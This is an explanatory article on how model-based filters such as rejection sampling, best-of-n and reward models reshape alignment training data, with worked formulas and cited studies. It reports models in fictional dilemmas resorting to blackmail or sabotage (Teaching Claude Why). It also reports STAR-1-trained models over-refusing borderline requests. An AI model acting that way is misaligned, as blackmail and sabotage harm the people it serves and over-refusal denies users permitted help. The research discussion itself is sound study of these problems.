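# What filtering by a model does to alignment training data

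## What does it mean to filter alignment data with a model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, which gives it wide knowledge but does not make it a usable assistant. They then train it on examples of good conduct, such as refusing a dangerous request, admitting doubt, or giving careful advice to someone facing a hard choice. These examples are its alignment training data.

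Writing alignment training examples by hand is slow, so developers now have language models do most of it. In *Lecture 2* of a course on this kind of training, Lambert describes model-written data as the dominant source of fine-tuning examples and quality filtering as essential to it. Usually, a language model called the generator writes candidate answers, and a filter selects which of them enter the training data. The filter is often a language model too, but it can also be an ordinary program that runs tests on computer code.

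### From prompts to a trained model

Lambert's textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling* calls the procedure one of the most widely used and least documented in the field, and breaks it into four steps. The developer chooses prompts, which are questions and requests. The generator writes several answers to each prompt, which differ because a language model picks each token at random according to probabilities it computes. The filter scores every answer. The developer keeps the high-scoring answers and fine-tunes a model on them.

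That last step is supervised fine-tuning, done the same way as with answers from human writers. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make each next token in an example more probable given the tokens before it. The prompt usually serves only as context, so the model learns to answer prompts rather than write them. Discarded answers are not used in the calculation, and the training data contains no record of them, their number or their scores.

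Some developers then repeat the round, using the newly trained model as the generator. Other projects train a small model on the selected answers of a large one.

The term "rejection sampling" comes from statistics, where it means drawing from a simple distribution and accepting or rejecting each draw by a test, because the distribution of interest is too complicated to draw from directly. For language models, the complicated distribution is the distribution of good answers to a prompt. Nobody has a formula for it, so the filter's score is used in place of one.

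Small choices in the selection step can matter a good deal. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers each, and compares two rules that both keep five answers:

| Prompt | Scores of the four answers | Kept by "best per prompt" | Kept by "top five overall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
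| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

Under the overall ranking, prompt 3 contributes two answers and prompt 5 drops out. If prompt 5 stood for a kind of question on which even good answers score low, such as questions with no settled answer, the ranking would remove that whole kind of question from the training data along with the weak answers.

### Reward models, judges and verifiers

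A reward model gives each answer a score. To train one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer a rater preferred. In the standard (Bradley-Terry) model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If A scores 1 point higher than B, the probability is 73%, and if A scores 2 points higher, it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences more likely.

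That formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding any constant to all of a prompt's scores would fit the data equally well. Scores for different prompts may be comparable in practice, but the training objective does not guarantee it. This is a reason to be warier of the "top five overall" rule than of the "best per prompt" rule.

A judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions for grading. It needs no preference data of its own, and a developer can change its grading standard by editing those instructions. When it also writes objections to an answer, developers tend to call it a critic.

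Verifiers return only pass or fail. An answer matcher compares a final result with the known one, a unit test runs a piece of code, and a proof checker checks each line of a formal proof. They need something checkable, which most alignment data lacks. There is no unit test, for example, for good advice to a grieving person. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, distinguishes easily verified tasks, which simple rules and test cases can handle, from the rest, which traditionally depend on a reward model trained on many human annotations. For the harder-to-verify tasks, DeepSeek has since replaced the conventional reward model with a language model that grades answers against lists of criteria called rubrics.

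In practice the categories overlap, because a model acting as a judge can do a verifier's job of checking answers against a reference. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes giving one of DeepSeek's language models both the correct answer and the generator's answer, and asking it whether the two agreed. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a similar check for free-form answers in a set of training examples on video. An answer passed only if the model that wrote it also rated it equivalent to the reference, with a stated confidence of at least 0.90.

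### Which answers stay

A developer can keep every answer that scores above a threshold. The number of answers kept then varies from prompt to prompt and can be zero.

Best-of-n works the other way: the generator writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Every prompt stays in the data, even if all n answers were poor. Only one answer per prompt stays, even if all n were good and no two alike. (Many chat products also use best-of-n without any training, to pick the answer that a user receives.)

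When a verifier is available, the natural rule is to keep every attempt that passes. *Marathoner* (2026), a project on AI agents for very long tasks, ran a large model on about 53,000 tasks and kept only the attempts that passed every unit test. That left 40,820 attempts for fine-tuning a smaller model. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* that this rule discards a large share of the attempts on hard tasks, many of which may be partly correct. They had a critic grade every step, then trained on the sound steps of failed attempts while leaving the faulty steps visible as context. On a benchmark of software repairs, this raised the success rate by 3.7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points when failed attempts were discarded, so the failed attempts evidently contained useful training data.

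Developers also combine the rules. *RubricHub* (2026) pools answers from several models, scores each against a rubric written for the question, drops those below a threshold, and keeps the best of the remainder.

### STAR-1: from 40,961 instructions to 1,000 examples

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built *STAR-1*, a small safety data set, to make these models handle harmful requests properly. They gathered 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 existing collections and removed duplicates and near-duplicates, which left 40,961. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, including self-harm, privacy and criminal behaviour. The generator, DeepSeek-R1, received each instruction with a written policy for its category and produced a chain of thought and an answer.

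Wang and colleagues set aside instructions that fit none of their eight categories, which were classed as "Other". Some of these were harmless, and some were borderline, such as those on politically controversial topics that different countries handle differently. The researchers wanted only instructions that people agree are harmful, so their choice of prompts removed contested questions before a judge had graded anything.

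GPT-4o then scored each example from 0 to 10 on three criteria: whether it was safe, whether it applied the relevant policy rules and no others, and whether the reasoning was logical and matched the answer. Wang and colleagues kept only the 2,368 examples that scored 10 on all three, about 6% of the 40,961. To balance the set, they then removed examples one at a time from the most over-represented sources and categories until 1,000 remained.

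The grading instructions suggest what kinds of answers the filter removed. On safety, a score of 8 or 9 meant "slightly risky wording but not misleading or harmful". On relevance, an answer that applied only the right rules but quoted most of their content instead of all of it got a 9. The filter could therefore remove a harmless and correct answer because of its phrasing. The totals do not show how many such answers it removed. The balancing step could not restore them, because it evened out topics and sources without considering how the answers themselves differed.

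The filter worked by its own standard. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on 1,000 top-scoring examples and, separately, on 1,000 examples with an average score of 7.7. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gave safe responses 90.3% of the time after training on the top-scoring examples and 76.0% after training on the others. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 93.3% and 83.9%. Because the comparison was between top-scoring and middling examples, it does not show how a random sample from the same pool would have done.

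As a side effect, the fine-tuned models refused too often on a test of borderline queries. Adding as many as 915 harmless requests with helpful answers to the training data raised the average rate of appropriate engagement from 68.9% to 78.1%, but lowered the average safety rate from 94.0% to 90.3%. The filter is probably not the only cause of the excess refusals, because all 1,000 original prompts were harmful requests, and a model trained only on those may well become too cautious whichever answers the filter keeps.

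### The same score as a reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) instead uses the score as a reward. The model in training writes answers, a reward model, judge or verifier scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. The updated model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. When the reward comes from human preferences, developers commonly maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), the average reward of answers y to prompts x minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model, π_ref, which is usually the starting point. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution over answers, π, has moved from the reference model's, and β sets the weight of the penalty. PPO and GRPO are two common algorithms. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average, so low-scoring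 answers contribute to learning, whereas filtered fine-tuning drops them.

One set of criteria can serve as both a filter and a reward. RubricHub uses its rubrics to select answers for fine-tuning in one stage and to supply the reward in another. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) does much the same with a constitution, a written set of rules for a model's conduct. It first fine-tuned on answers and reasoning filtered for consistency with the constitution, then ran 60 steps of GRPO in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each new answer against the same rules.

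### From Llama 2 to current practice

Meta's Llama 2-Chat, released in 2023, is the best-known early case of filtering alignment data with a model. The developers sampled several answers to each prompt from their most recent model, scored them with their best reward model and fine-tuned on the top answer. They relied on this method alone until the fourth of five versions, and then began running PPO on top of it. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, produced the samples, and the smaller Llama 2-Chat models trained on its filtered answers.

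Llama 2 also offers an early hint that filtering can cause a model to lose abilities. The third version was trained only on samples from the second, and it improved overall but became worse at some things, including rhyming lines in poems. Meta's developers added the best answers from earlier rounds back to the training data and reported a considerable improvement, but gave no figures. They saw the problem as forgetting, and an informal look at some poems is not enough to tell whether the filter caused it.

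By 2025 developers were fine-tuning models on filtered data between rounds of RL. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek used rejection sampling to collect about 600,000 reasoning examples from a model already trained with RL, and added about 200,000 other examples, such as writing and factual questions. It then fine-tuned on this mixture and ran another round of RL, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

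*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), another NVIDIA report, describes all three kinds of filter. For chat, a reward model picked the best of several answers at each turn. A judge screened science examples for format and quality of reasoning. For GPU code, tests removed programs that failed to compile or gave wrong numbers, and NVIDIA kept the fastest of the rest. NVIDIA also translated 45,000 safety examples into six languages, translated them back into English, and dropped the 10 to 15% that differed too much from the original. Staff checked the highest- and lowest-scoring translations by hand, which would confirm that the filter caught obvious failures but would not reveal good translations that scored just below the cutoff. NVIDIA largely reused these methods for chat and safety data in Nemotron 3.5 (October 2026).

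Filtering has limits even when the filter works as intended, because it can only choose among the answers that the generator has written. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at Anthropic to stop a model from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmail or sabotage. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas, after a judge had removed every case of misconduct. The rate of misconduct in their tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Filtering by a reward model's score did worse, which they attribute to the reward model's poor calibration on what good conduct looked like in this setting. Changing the generator's instructions so that its answers reasoned openly about ethics helped much more. With the judge still removing misconduct, the best such instruction lowered the rate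 to about 3%.

### What selection does to a sample

Selection bias occurs when the chance of entering a sample depends on a trait that matters to the question. For example, a list of investment funds might include only those still open. Funds with poor returns close more often, so the average return on the list is higher than what investors in general earned. Even if every entry is accurate, the missing funds cause an error whose size can't be worked out from the list alone.

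Filtering is meant to select answers for quality, but a filter's score can also depend on other things. A judge may mark down a sentence for sounding unsure. A reward model built on majority preferences may give a lower score to a view that few raters hold, or to a dialect that few of them speak. An answer matcher can reject a correct result because its format is unexpected. Each kind of answer enters the training data in proportion to how often the generator writes it and how often the filter keeps it, so a model trained on that data would learn the filter's preferences as if they were part of being right.

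What do filters remove besides bad answers? Does reinforcement learning, which can use the same scores but also learns from low-scoring answers, lose less than filtering does? We can work out mathematically what would follow from a given selection bias, but we have to measure whether real filters have that bias and, separately, whether the models trained afterwards inherit it.

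## How does a filter change what the model learns from?

Consider a single prompt. The generator writes answer y with probability p(y), and the filter keeps that answer with probability a(y), its acceptance rate. So the chance that a sampled answer is y and also passes is p(y) · a(y). These products add up to less than one, because some answers fail. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, gives the shares of the training data:

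q(y) = p(y) · a(y) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y) · a(y)

In the filtered distribution, the share of an answer y is its old share times its acceptance rate a(y), rescaled so that the shares add up to one. Some filters compare answers with each other, so whether y passes depends on what else the generator wrote. The formula still holds if a(y) is averaged over those other answers. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a broad class of filters. Its experiments used image and molecule generators, but the proof also applies to text.

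Here is an example with invented numbers. A generator gives four kinds of answer to a question. The filter often rejects wrong answers, but it also sometimes rejects correct answers that are hedged or unusual.

| Kind of answer | Old share | Acceptance rate | Product | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, correct | 50% | 0.90 | 0.45 | 74% |
| Hedged, correct | 20% | 0.45 | 0.09 | 15% |
| Unusual, correct | 10% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 8% |
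| Wrong | 20% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 3% |

The products add up to 0.61, so 61% of sampled answers pass. Wrong answers fall from 20% of sampled answers to about 3% of those that pass, which is what the developer wanted. Someone spot-checking the training data would find about 97% of it correct and see no sign of a problem.

To see what the filter's other preferences cost, compare it with one that accepts every kind of correct answer at 0.9. Under that filter the hedged share would rise from 20% to 24%, and the unusual share from 10% to 12%, since both would take up some of the room that the wrong answers left. The actual hedged share of 15% is therefore a bigger loss than it looks next to the original 20%. (A second round of filtering would start from the 15%.)

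A filter changes the mix of answers only through the ratios between their acceptance rates. If it accepted every kind of answer half as often, the shares would stay the same, and the developer would need twice as many samples. So a filter can be very strict without distorting the mix of valid answers. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) defines its ideal target distribution as one that excludes incorrect answers and preserves the relative probabilities of the correct ones. A perfect verifier would produce this distribution, and so would one whose only mistakes were rejecting correct answers, as long as it rejected every kind at the same rate.

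The formula also connects filtering to the RL objective from the previous section, which is average reward minus β times a KL penalty. Anil and colleagues show that q maximises this objective when the reward for answer y is β · log a(y). Passing hedged answers half as often as plain ones is therefore equivalent to subtracting β · log 2 from the reward for hedged answers.

A developer can use the same rule to protect variety. Anil and colleagues did this for molecules by setting the acceptance rate of each valid sample to one over the number of its copies in the batch, so that exactly one copy survives. Rare answers then make up a larger share of the data. For text, the hard part would be deciding which answers count as copies.

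### Traits that come along with the score

There is a shorter way to work out what happens to a single trait, such as hedging. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, write the change in a trait's average as

change = Cov(trait, acceptance) / (overall pass rate)

The covariance is positive if answers with the trait pass more often than other answers, negative if they pass less often, and zero if both pass equally often. In the example, 45% of hedged answers pass, compared with 61% of all answers. The covariance is 0.20 × (0.45 − 0.61) = −0.032, and dividing by 0.61 gives a fall of about 5 percentage points, from 20% to 15%. The identity holds regardless of why the trait and the score are related. A filter can remove hedged answers without any rule against hedging, for example because the generator hedges more on hard questions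 and answers to hard questions fail more often.

Pan and Pan measured a gap of this kind when they gave a language model, GLM-5.3, 1,000 arithmetic tasks and tested whether its final answer changed as it should after they intervened on the chain of reasoning. It did so at a rate 7.4 percentage points higher among the tasks the model had originally got right than among all the tasks. A filter for correct answers would therefore also have selected for answers that respond properly to changes in the reasoning, which is a welcome side effect. But the study is about how researchers evaluate models, and nobody trained a model on the selected answers, so it shows only that filtering for correctness can change how common an untested trait is among the answers that remain.

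With unlimited data and capacity, a model fine-tuned on q would write each answer as often as it appears in the data. Real fine-tuning stops well short of this, and a model may also carry a pattern over to prompts outside the data. The formula is therefore exact for the training data but gives only the expected direction of change for the trained model.

### Best-of-n

Under best-of-n, an answer's chance of being selected depends on the other candidates. If no two answers have the same score, each answer has a quantile u, the fraction of the generator's answers to this prompt that score below it. The winner of n draws has a quantile below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the share of answers at quantile u by the derivative of uⁿ, which is n · uⁿ⁻¹.

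For n = 16, selection multiplies an answer's share by a factor of 16 at the very top, about 3.3 at the 90th percentile, 0.21 at the 75th and 0.0005 at the median. The factor crosses 1 at about the 83rd percentile, so every answer below that loses share. Answers at the 75th percentile would usually count as good, yet best-of-16 cuts their share by about four fifths. The selected answer comes from the bottom half about once in 65,000 prompts.

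*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper on training a model to imitate best-of-n, derives the exact formula for the realistic case where the generator can write the same answer twice. The formula has the same power of n − 1 and a correction factor between 1 and n. The paper also points out that best-of-n depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Doubling all the scores, or taking their logarithms, would not change which answer wins. This makes the method robust to a reward model with an odd scale, but it also means the method treats a lead of 0.001 the same as a lead of 10.

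That matters when a filter has a slight but consistent dislike. Suppose that the answers to a prompt are all equally good, and that a group making up a share s of them always scores a hair below the rest. An answer from this group can win only if all n candidates belong to the group, so its share of the training data becomes sⁿ:

| Group's share before | After best-of-2 | After best-of-4 | After best-of-16 |
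|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 0.16% | less than one in 100 billion |
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.0015% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 19% |

If the filter deducts points for a style, best-of-16 would shrink that style to a fifth of the data, even if the generator uses it nine times out of ten. Under a threshold filter, the deduction would have no effect if responses with and without the style all still scored above the threshold.

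The sⁿ rule is an extreme case, because real scores vary for many reasons and that variation partly masks a small deduction. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and the filter deducts half a standard deviation from a group that makes up 20% of candidates. Under best-of-16, the group's share falls to about 9%, so it is much reduced but far from eliminated. The damage depends on the size of the deduction relative to the other differences between candidates. It will be worst when the candidates are otherwise about equally good, as may well happen when a strong generator answers a question of judgement.

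### How far best-of-n moves the distribution

Researchers often summarise the effect of best-of-n by its KL divergence from the generator, which is the average, over the selected answers, of the logarithm of the factor above. The logarithm of n · uⁿ⁻¹ is log n + (n − 1) · log u, and the average of log u over the winners is −1/n. The result is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, this is about 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. Each quadrupling of n adds a little over 1, so the distribution moves quite slowly by this measure.

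*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, though many papers have used it as if it were always exact. In the paper's counterexample, a generator has two possible answers, each with probability one half. As n grows, best-of-n soon picks the better answer almost every time, so the distribution can barely move any further. The true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit.

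The formula is nearly exact when the generator is unlikely to write the same answer twice among its n attempts. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, or 480δ for n = 16. Long answers easily meet this condition because any particular paragraph is extremely improbable, but short factual answers do not. Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose for "What is the capital of France?" even when n was about 20.

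They also bound the win rate, the probability that a best-of-n answer scores higher than a fresh answer from the generator (a tie counts as half). Each of the n + 1 answers (n for best-of-n and one for the opponent) is equally likely to score highest, so without ties best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1), or 94% for n = 16. Ties can only lower this. In the two-answer example the win rate levels off at 75%, because the opponent is also the better answer half the time, which makes a tie. The filter's own score decides these wins, so a 94% win rate would not be evidence that the answers are better by any other standard.

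If a threshold passes a fraction w of the generator's answers, each passing answer's share grows by a factor of 1/w, the KL divergence is log(1/w), and the win rate is 1 − w/2. A threshold with the same KL divergence as best-of-16 would pass about 16% of answers and win 92% of the time. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n gives a higher win rate for the same KL divergence, and in their examples it comes close to the best possible. But best-of-n favors the very top scores, while a threshold keeps the passing answers in their original proportions. A developer who wants to preserve those proportions might reasonably accept a slightly lower win rate.

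A small KL divergence is also weak evidence that a filter has removed nothing. Beirami and colleagues treat it as a sign that a model has kept the generator's abilities, and as an overall measure it probably is one. But a filter that deleted a group making up 20% of the data and changed nothing else would have a KL divergence of log(1/0.8), or about 0.22, which is roughly an eighth of the figure for ordinary best-of-16.

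### Some prompts drop out

Across many prompts, a filter also changes how often each one appears in the training data. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the simplest way to choose prompts is to reuse all of those from the first stage of fine-tuning. Even then, the mix of prompts after filtering can differ greatly from the original mix.

Suppose that a developer samples 8 answers to every prompt and keeps all that pass. If the generator solves a prompt 90% of the time, that prompt contributes 7.2 kept answers on average. If it solves another prompt 5% of the time, that one contributes 0.4, and the chance that it contributes none is 0.95⁸, or 66%. Both prompts received equal effort, but the easy one ends up with 18 times as many training examples. (Best-of-n would give them one each.)

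*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that filtering for correct answers left the hardest problems underrepresented in MetaMathQA, a widely used mathematics training set. MetaMathQA's developers had sampled answers to problems from the MATH training set and kept the correct ones. Human annotators had sorted those problems into five levels of difficulty, and the hardest level was the largest. After filtering, 51.1% of the problems in that level had no new answer, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the kept answers.

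Most of those problems were solvable. Tong and colleagues drew more than 100 answers to each problem in a test set from a model with 7 billion parameters, and the model solved 90% of the problems at least once. They tried two remedies, both with a cap on the number of attempts. One kept sampling until every problem had 40 correct answers, and the other aimed for more correct answers on harder problems, up to 192. Models fine-tuned on the resulting data did better across six mathematics benchmarks than models fine-tuned on the same amount of data from ordinary rejection sampling. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a version that uses less compute. It gives every problem 2 attempts, then gives 10 more to those still unsolved and 100 more to the remainder. A problem that the generator solves 5% of the time has only a 0.3% chance of remaining unsolved after all 112 attempts.

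Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, worked out how to divide a fixed number of samples among prompts. Each kept answer contributes a gradient, the direction in which training would adjust the model's parameters. The average gradient over a prompt's kept answers is an estimate of the average over all the answers that could pass, and it is noisier when fewer answers are kept. The total noise is smallest when the number of samples for each prompt is proportional to G/√p, where p is the prompt's acceptance rate and G is the typical size of its gradients. If G were the same for the two prompts above, the hard one would get about 13 of their 16 samples, and its chance of having no kept answer would fall from 66% to 51%.

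Their final version changes this rule for the hardest prompts, giving a prompt fewer and fewer samples as its acceptance rate approaches zero. They reason that such a prompt is probably beyond the model, or that the verifier cannot evaluate it, perhaps because the reference answer is wrong. This is sensible for mathematics. But a prompt whose good answers the verifier fails to recognise would look just like an impossible one, and would lose its samples too.

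The gain in accuracy depended on the size of the model. Yao and colleagues re-estimated the acceptance rates during training and compared their method with the same training on equal numbers of samples. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, their method raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks to 39.6%, compared with 36.4% for the baseline, and needed two to four times fewer updates to reach a given level. For a model with 7 billion parameters, both methods ended at 49.1%, although theirs again trained faster. A stronger model fails outright on fewer prompts, so there may have been less to correct.

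### Dropping prompts on purpose

Some developers deliberately remove difficult or unclear prompts. The main studies of this practice concern direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Since these filters drop whole prompts, a developer could also apply them before filtered fine-tuning.

In *R.I.P*, a paper from Meta, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) judged prompts by the answers they produced. They sampled 64 answers to each of 20,000 prompts from real users, scored them with a reward model, and paired the best answer with the worst. They kept a prompt only if its worst answer was above the median for worst answers in both score and length, and the score gap between its best and worst answers was smaller than the median gap. They reasoned that an unclear prompt makes the model guess, which leads to some poor answers and a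 wide spread of scores. The filter kept 4,538 prompts and dropped the other 77%. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to general requests, the trained model's win rate rose from 48.4% without filtering to 57.8% with it.

Yu and colleagues also found that their filter removed all of the prompts that GPT-4 had rated as low in quality, about 32% of the original set, and all of the 12% that they classed as unsafe because GPT-4 had refused them at least once in three tries. Answers to such prompts tend to be short and to score badly, so the tests on the worst answer caught nearly all of them. Removing unsafe prompts may suit a data set about helpfulness, but in alignment data those prompts would teach a model when to refuse. Yu and colleagues note that their reward had no explicit safety criteria and that future work should evaluate safety.

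The test on the gap has a similar weakness. A wide gap means the reward model rates some answers far above others. A muddled prompt could cause that, but so could a clear question with several defensible answers if the reward model scores only some of them highly. A benchmark of general requests would be unlikely to show the loss of such questions.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, dropped examples that were hard to learn. They trained models on half of a preference data set and used them to predict which answer raters had preferred in the other half. The worse the prediction, the harder they considered the example. Keeping only the easiest half of one large data set raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16%.

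Gao and colleagues argue that the difficult examples exceeded the models' capacity. They found that the best share of the data to keep grew from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. They also tested whether the difficult examples were mislabeled by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the hardest 40% of examples, which did not help. If they are right about capacity, the right amount of filtering depends on the model as well as the data, and a cutoff tuned on a small model would discard examples that a larger one could use. Their measure counts an example as difficult when the rest of the data does not predict the rater's choice, so filtering could also discard sincere but uncommon preferences.

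### Weighting the kept answers

The standard statistical correction for selection bias is to weight each selected item by one over its chance of selection. In the four-answer example, the filter would keep 450 plain, 90 hedged, 50 unusual and 20 wrong answers out of 1,000 sampled. Dividing each number by its acceptance rate recovers the original counts of 500, 200, 100 and 200. During fine-tuning, the developer would multiply each example's contribution by its weight.

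The full correction also restores the wrong answers, as the last number shows, because each of the 20 that the filter accepted would count ten times. A developer wants to undo the filter's bias against hedging but keep its bias against errors, and so has to calculate the weights from acceptance rates among valid answers alone. To estimate those rates, people would have to grade a random sample of the generator's answers, including ones that the filter rejected.

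In *When Edit Localization Amplifies Relative Selection Bias*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) analyse the remedy for a similar bias, which arises in training on human corrections when the outputs that people choose to correct are not a random sample. They confirm that weighting by the inverse of the true selection probabilities recovers the original average, and they show how easily estimated probabilities can fail. Suppose that half of all records have the value 0 and a 10% chance of selection, and the other half have the value 2 and a 90% chance. The true average is 1.0, but the average of the selected records is 1.8. An analyst who cannot distinguish the two groups will estimate a 50% chance for every record. That estimate is right on average, but it makes all the weights equal, so the weighted average is still 1.8. Similarly, a developer who estimated acceptance rates for each topic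 would not correct a bias against a particular way of phrasing things.

Pan and Pan's arithmetic tasks illustrate how much a plausible measure can miss. They grouped the tasks by the number of operations open to their intervention, which they used as a proxy for difficulty. Differences between these groups accounted for 42.8% of the 7.4-point gap. The rest arose among tasks with the same count, so weighting by the count alone could not be relied on to remove it.

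Large weights add noise even when they are correct. If the filter passes only one in 1,000 unusual answers, that answer has to represent all 1,000, and its peculiarities get the same large weight as the features it shares with the others. Developers can cap the weights to limit this noise, but that leaves part of the original bias in place. Zhang and colleagues add that the noise depends on the examples as well as the weights, so there is no general rule for where to set the cap.

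A simpler way to weight prompts is to divide each prompt's contribution by its number of kept answers, so that every prompt with at least one kept answer counts equally. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, as the number of samples grows, this amounts to maximising the average logarithm of the pass rate, which gives extra weight to prompts the model rarely solves. With 8 samples the correction is incomplete, because the prompt with a 5% pass rate has no kept answers 66% of the time. On average it therefore has about a third of the weight of the easy prompt.

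Giving such prompts more weight would fix the average, but Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *SERA* that it would do so by amplifying the few lucky successes, and the chance of having no success to learn from would stay the same. Their formula implies that with a 5% pass rate and 8 samples, the variance would grow about elevenfold. They instead moved samples from easy prompts to hard ones, keeping the total fixed. Compared with giving every prompt the same number of samples, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's chance of solving a problem at least once in 512 attempts by 7.0 percentage points on one competition mathematics benchmark and by 6.7 points on another. Both methods are forms of RL, but for a given pass rate and number of samples, a filter has the same chance of having no success to keep.

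Weighting can't help with an answer that the filter never accepts, because the data contain no examples of it to weight. The same problem can occur when the acceptance rate is slightly above zero. Under the sⁿ rule, a group with a 20% share would first appear in best-of-16 data after about 150 billion prompts on average. Taking more samples per prompt would make this worse, since the group would have to fill more places to win. When part of a population has no chance of selection, Zhang and colleagues see two options, either to stop claiming that the data represent it or to collect examples from it another way. For alignment data, the second option means changing the filter or adding the missing answers without filtering them.

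## Are hedged answers filtered out?

Even a perfect verifier can reduce the share of answers that are hedged. Suppose a generator states 70 of 100 answers plainly and hedges the other 30, and that 90% of the plain answers and half of the hedged ones are right. A perfect verifier keeps 63 plain answers and 15 hedged ones, so the hedged share falls from 30% to 19%. The better a generator is at hedging where it is likely to be wrong, the more of its hedged answers the verifier removes.

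The verifier also removes the link between hedging and error from the training data. Among the original 100 answers, hedged ones were five times as likely to be wrong as plain ones, but all 78 answers that passed the verifier are right. An answer that says only "I don't know" never enters the data, because it contains no result for the verifier to match.

Real models hedge less sensibly than in the example. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that the models it tested hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. These rates imply that about 17% of all answers were hedged and that a filter that removed every wrong answer would cut this to 11%, which is about the same proportional loss as in the example.

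Part of the useful pattern may survive, depending on where the generator hedged. If it hedges mainly on hard questions, the remaining hedges are still on hard questions, where a model could learn to use them, and keeping one right answer per question would restore many of the lost hedges. But if it hedges on the weaker of its answers to the same question, hedges are lost within each question, so keeping one right answer per question does not help.

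Some evidence supports the more hopeful case. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that left out what they referred to. Models hedged 16.4% of their right answers to these questions, compared with 8.2% for fully specified ones, and a perfect filter would preserve that difference. But only 27 of 471 attempted answers to the incomplete questions stated an assumption or noted the missing context first, and 52.0% were wrong. A filter with one reference answer would keep the guesses that happened to match it, and the data would rarely show that they were guesses.

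### Reward models

Many filters are also biased against hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early measurement of this bias in an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The test paired questions about the capitals of countries with opening phrases of the kind that language models use. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty 0.82, and openings that expressed doubt, such as "I think it's", −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and doubtful openings corresponds to a rater who prefers the plain version 99.7% of the time.

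That reward model is now old, but newer ones have the same problem. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models, including the OpenAssistant one, on questions with known answers. They compared "The answer is ..." with the same answer after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When they hedged only the right answer, the models' accuracy at ranking it above the wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 to 30.6. The OpenAssistant model had the smallest drop, but it had little accuracy to lose. On school mathematics problems, it was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

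One of the five, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, led a standard leaderboard of reward models at the time. It scored a hedged right answer above an unhedged wrong one in only 26.5% of cases on school mathematics and 46.3% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. A filter built on it would therefore often discard a hedged right answer and keep a confident wrong one. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher in at most 10% of cases on each of the four test sets.

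However, preferring a plain answer isn't a bias when the answer is right, because a hedge would only make it less useful. Fein and colleagues define the ideal order, from best to worst, as right and plain, right and hedged, wrong and hedged, then wrong and plain.

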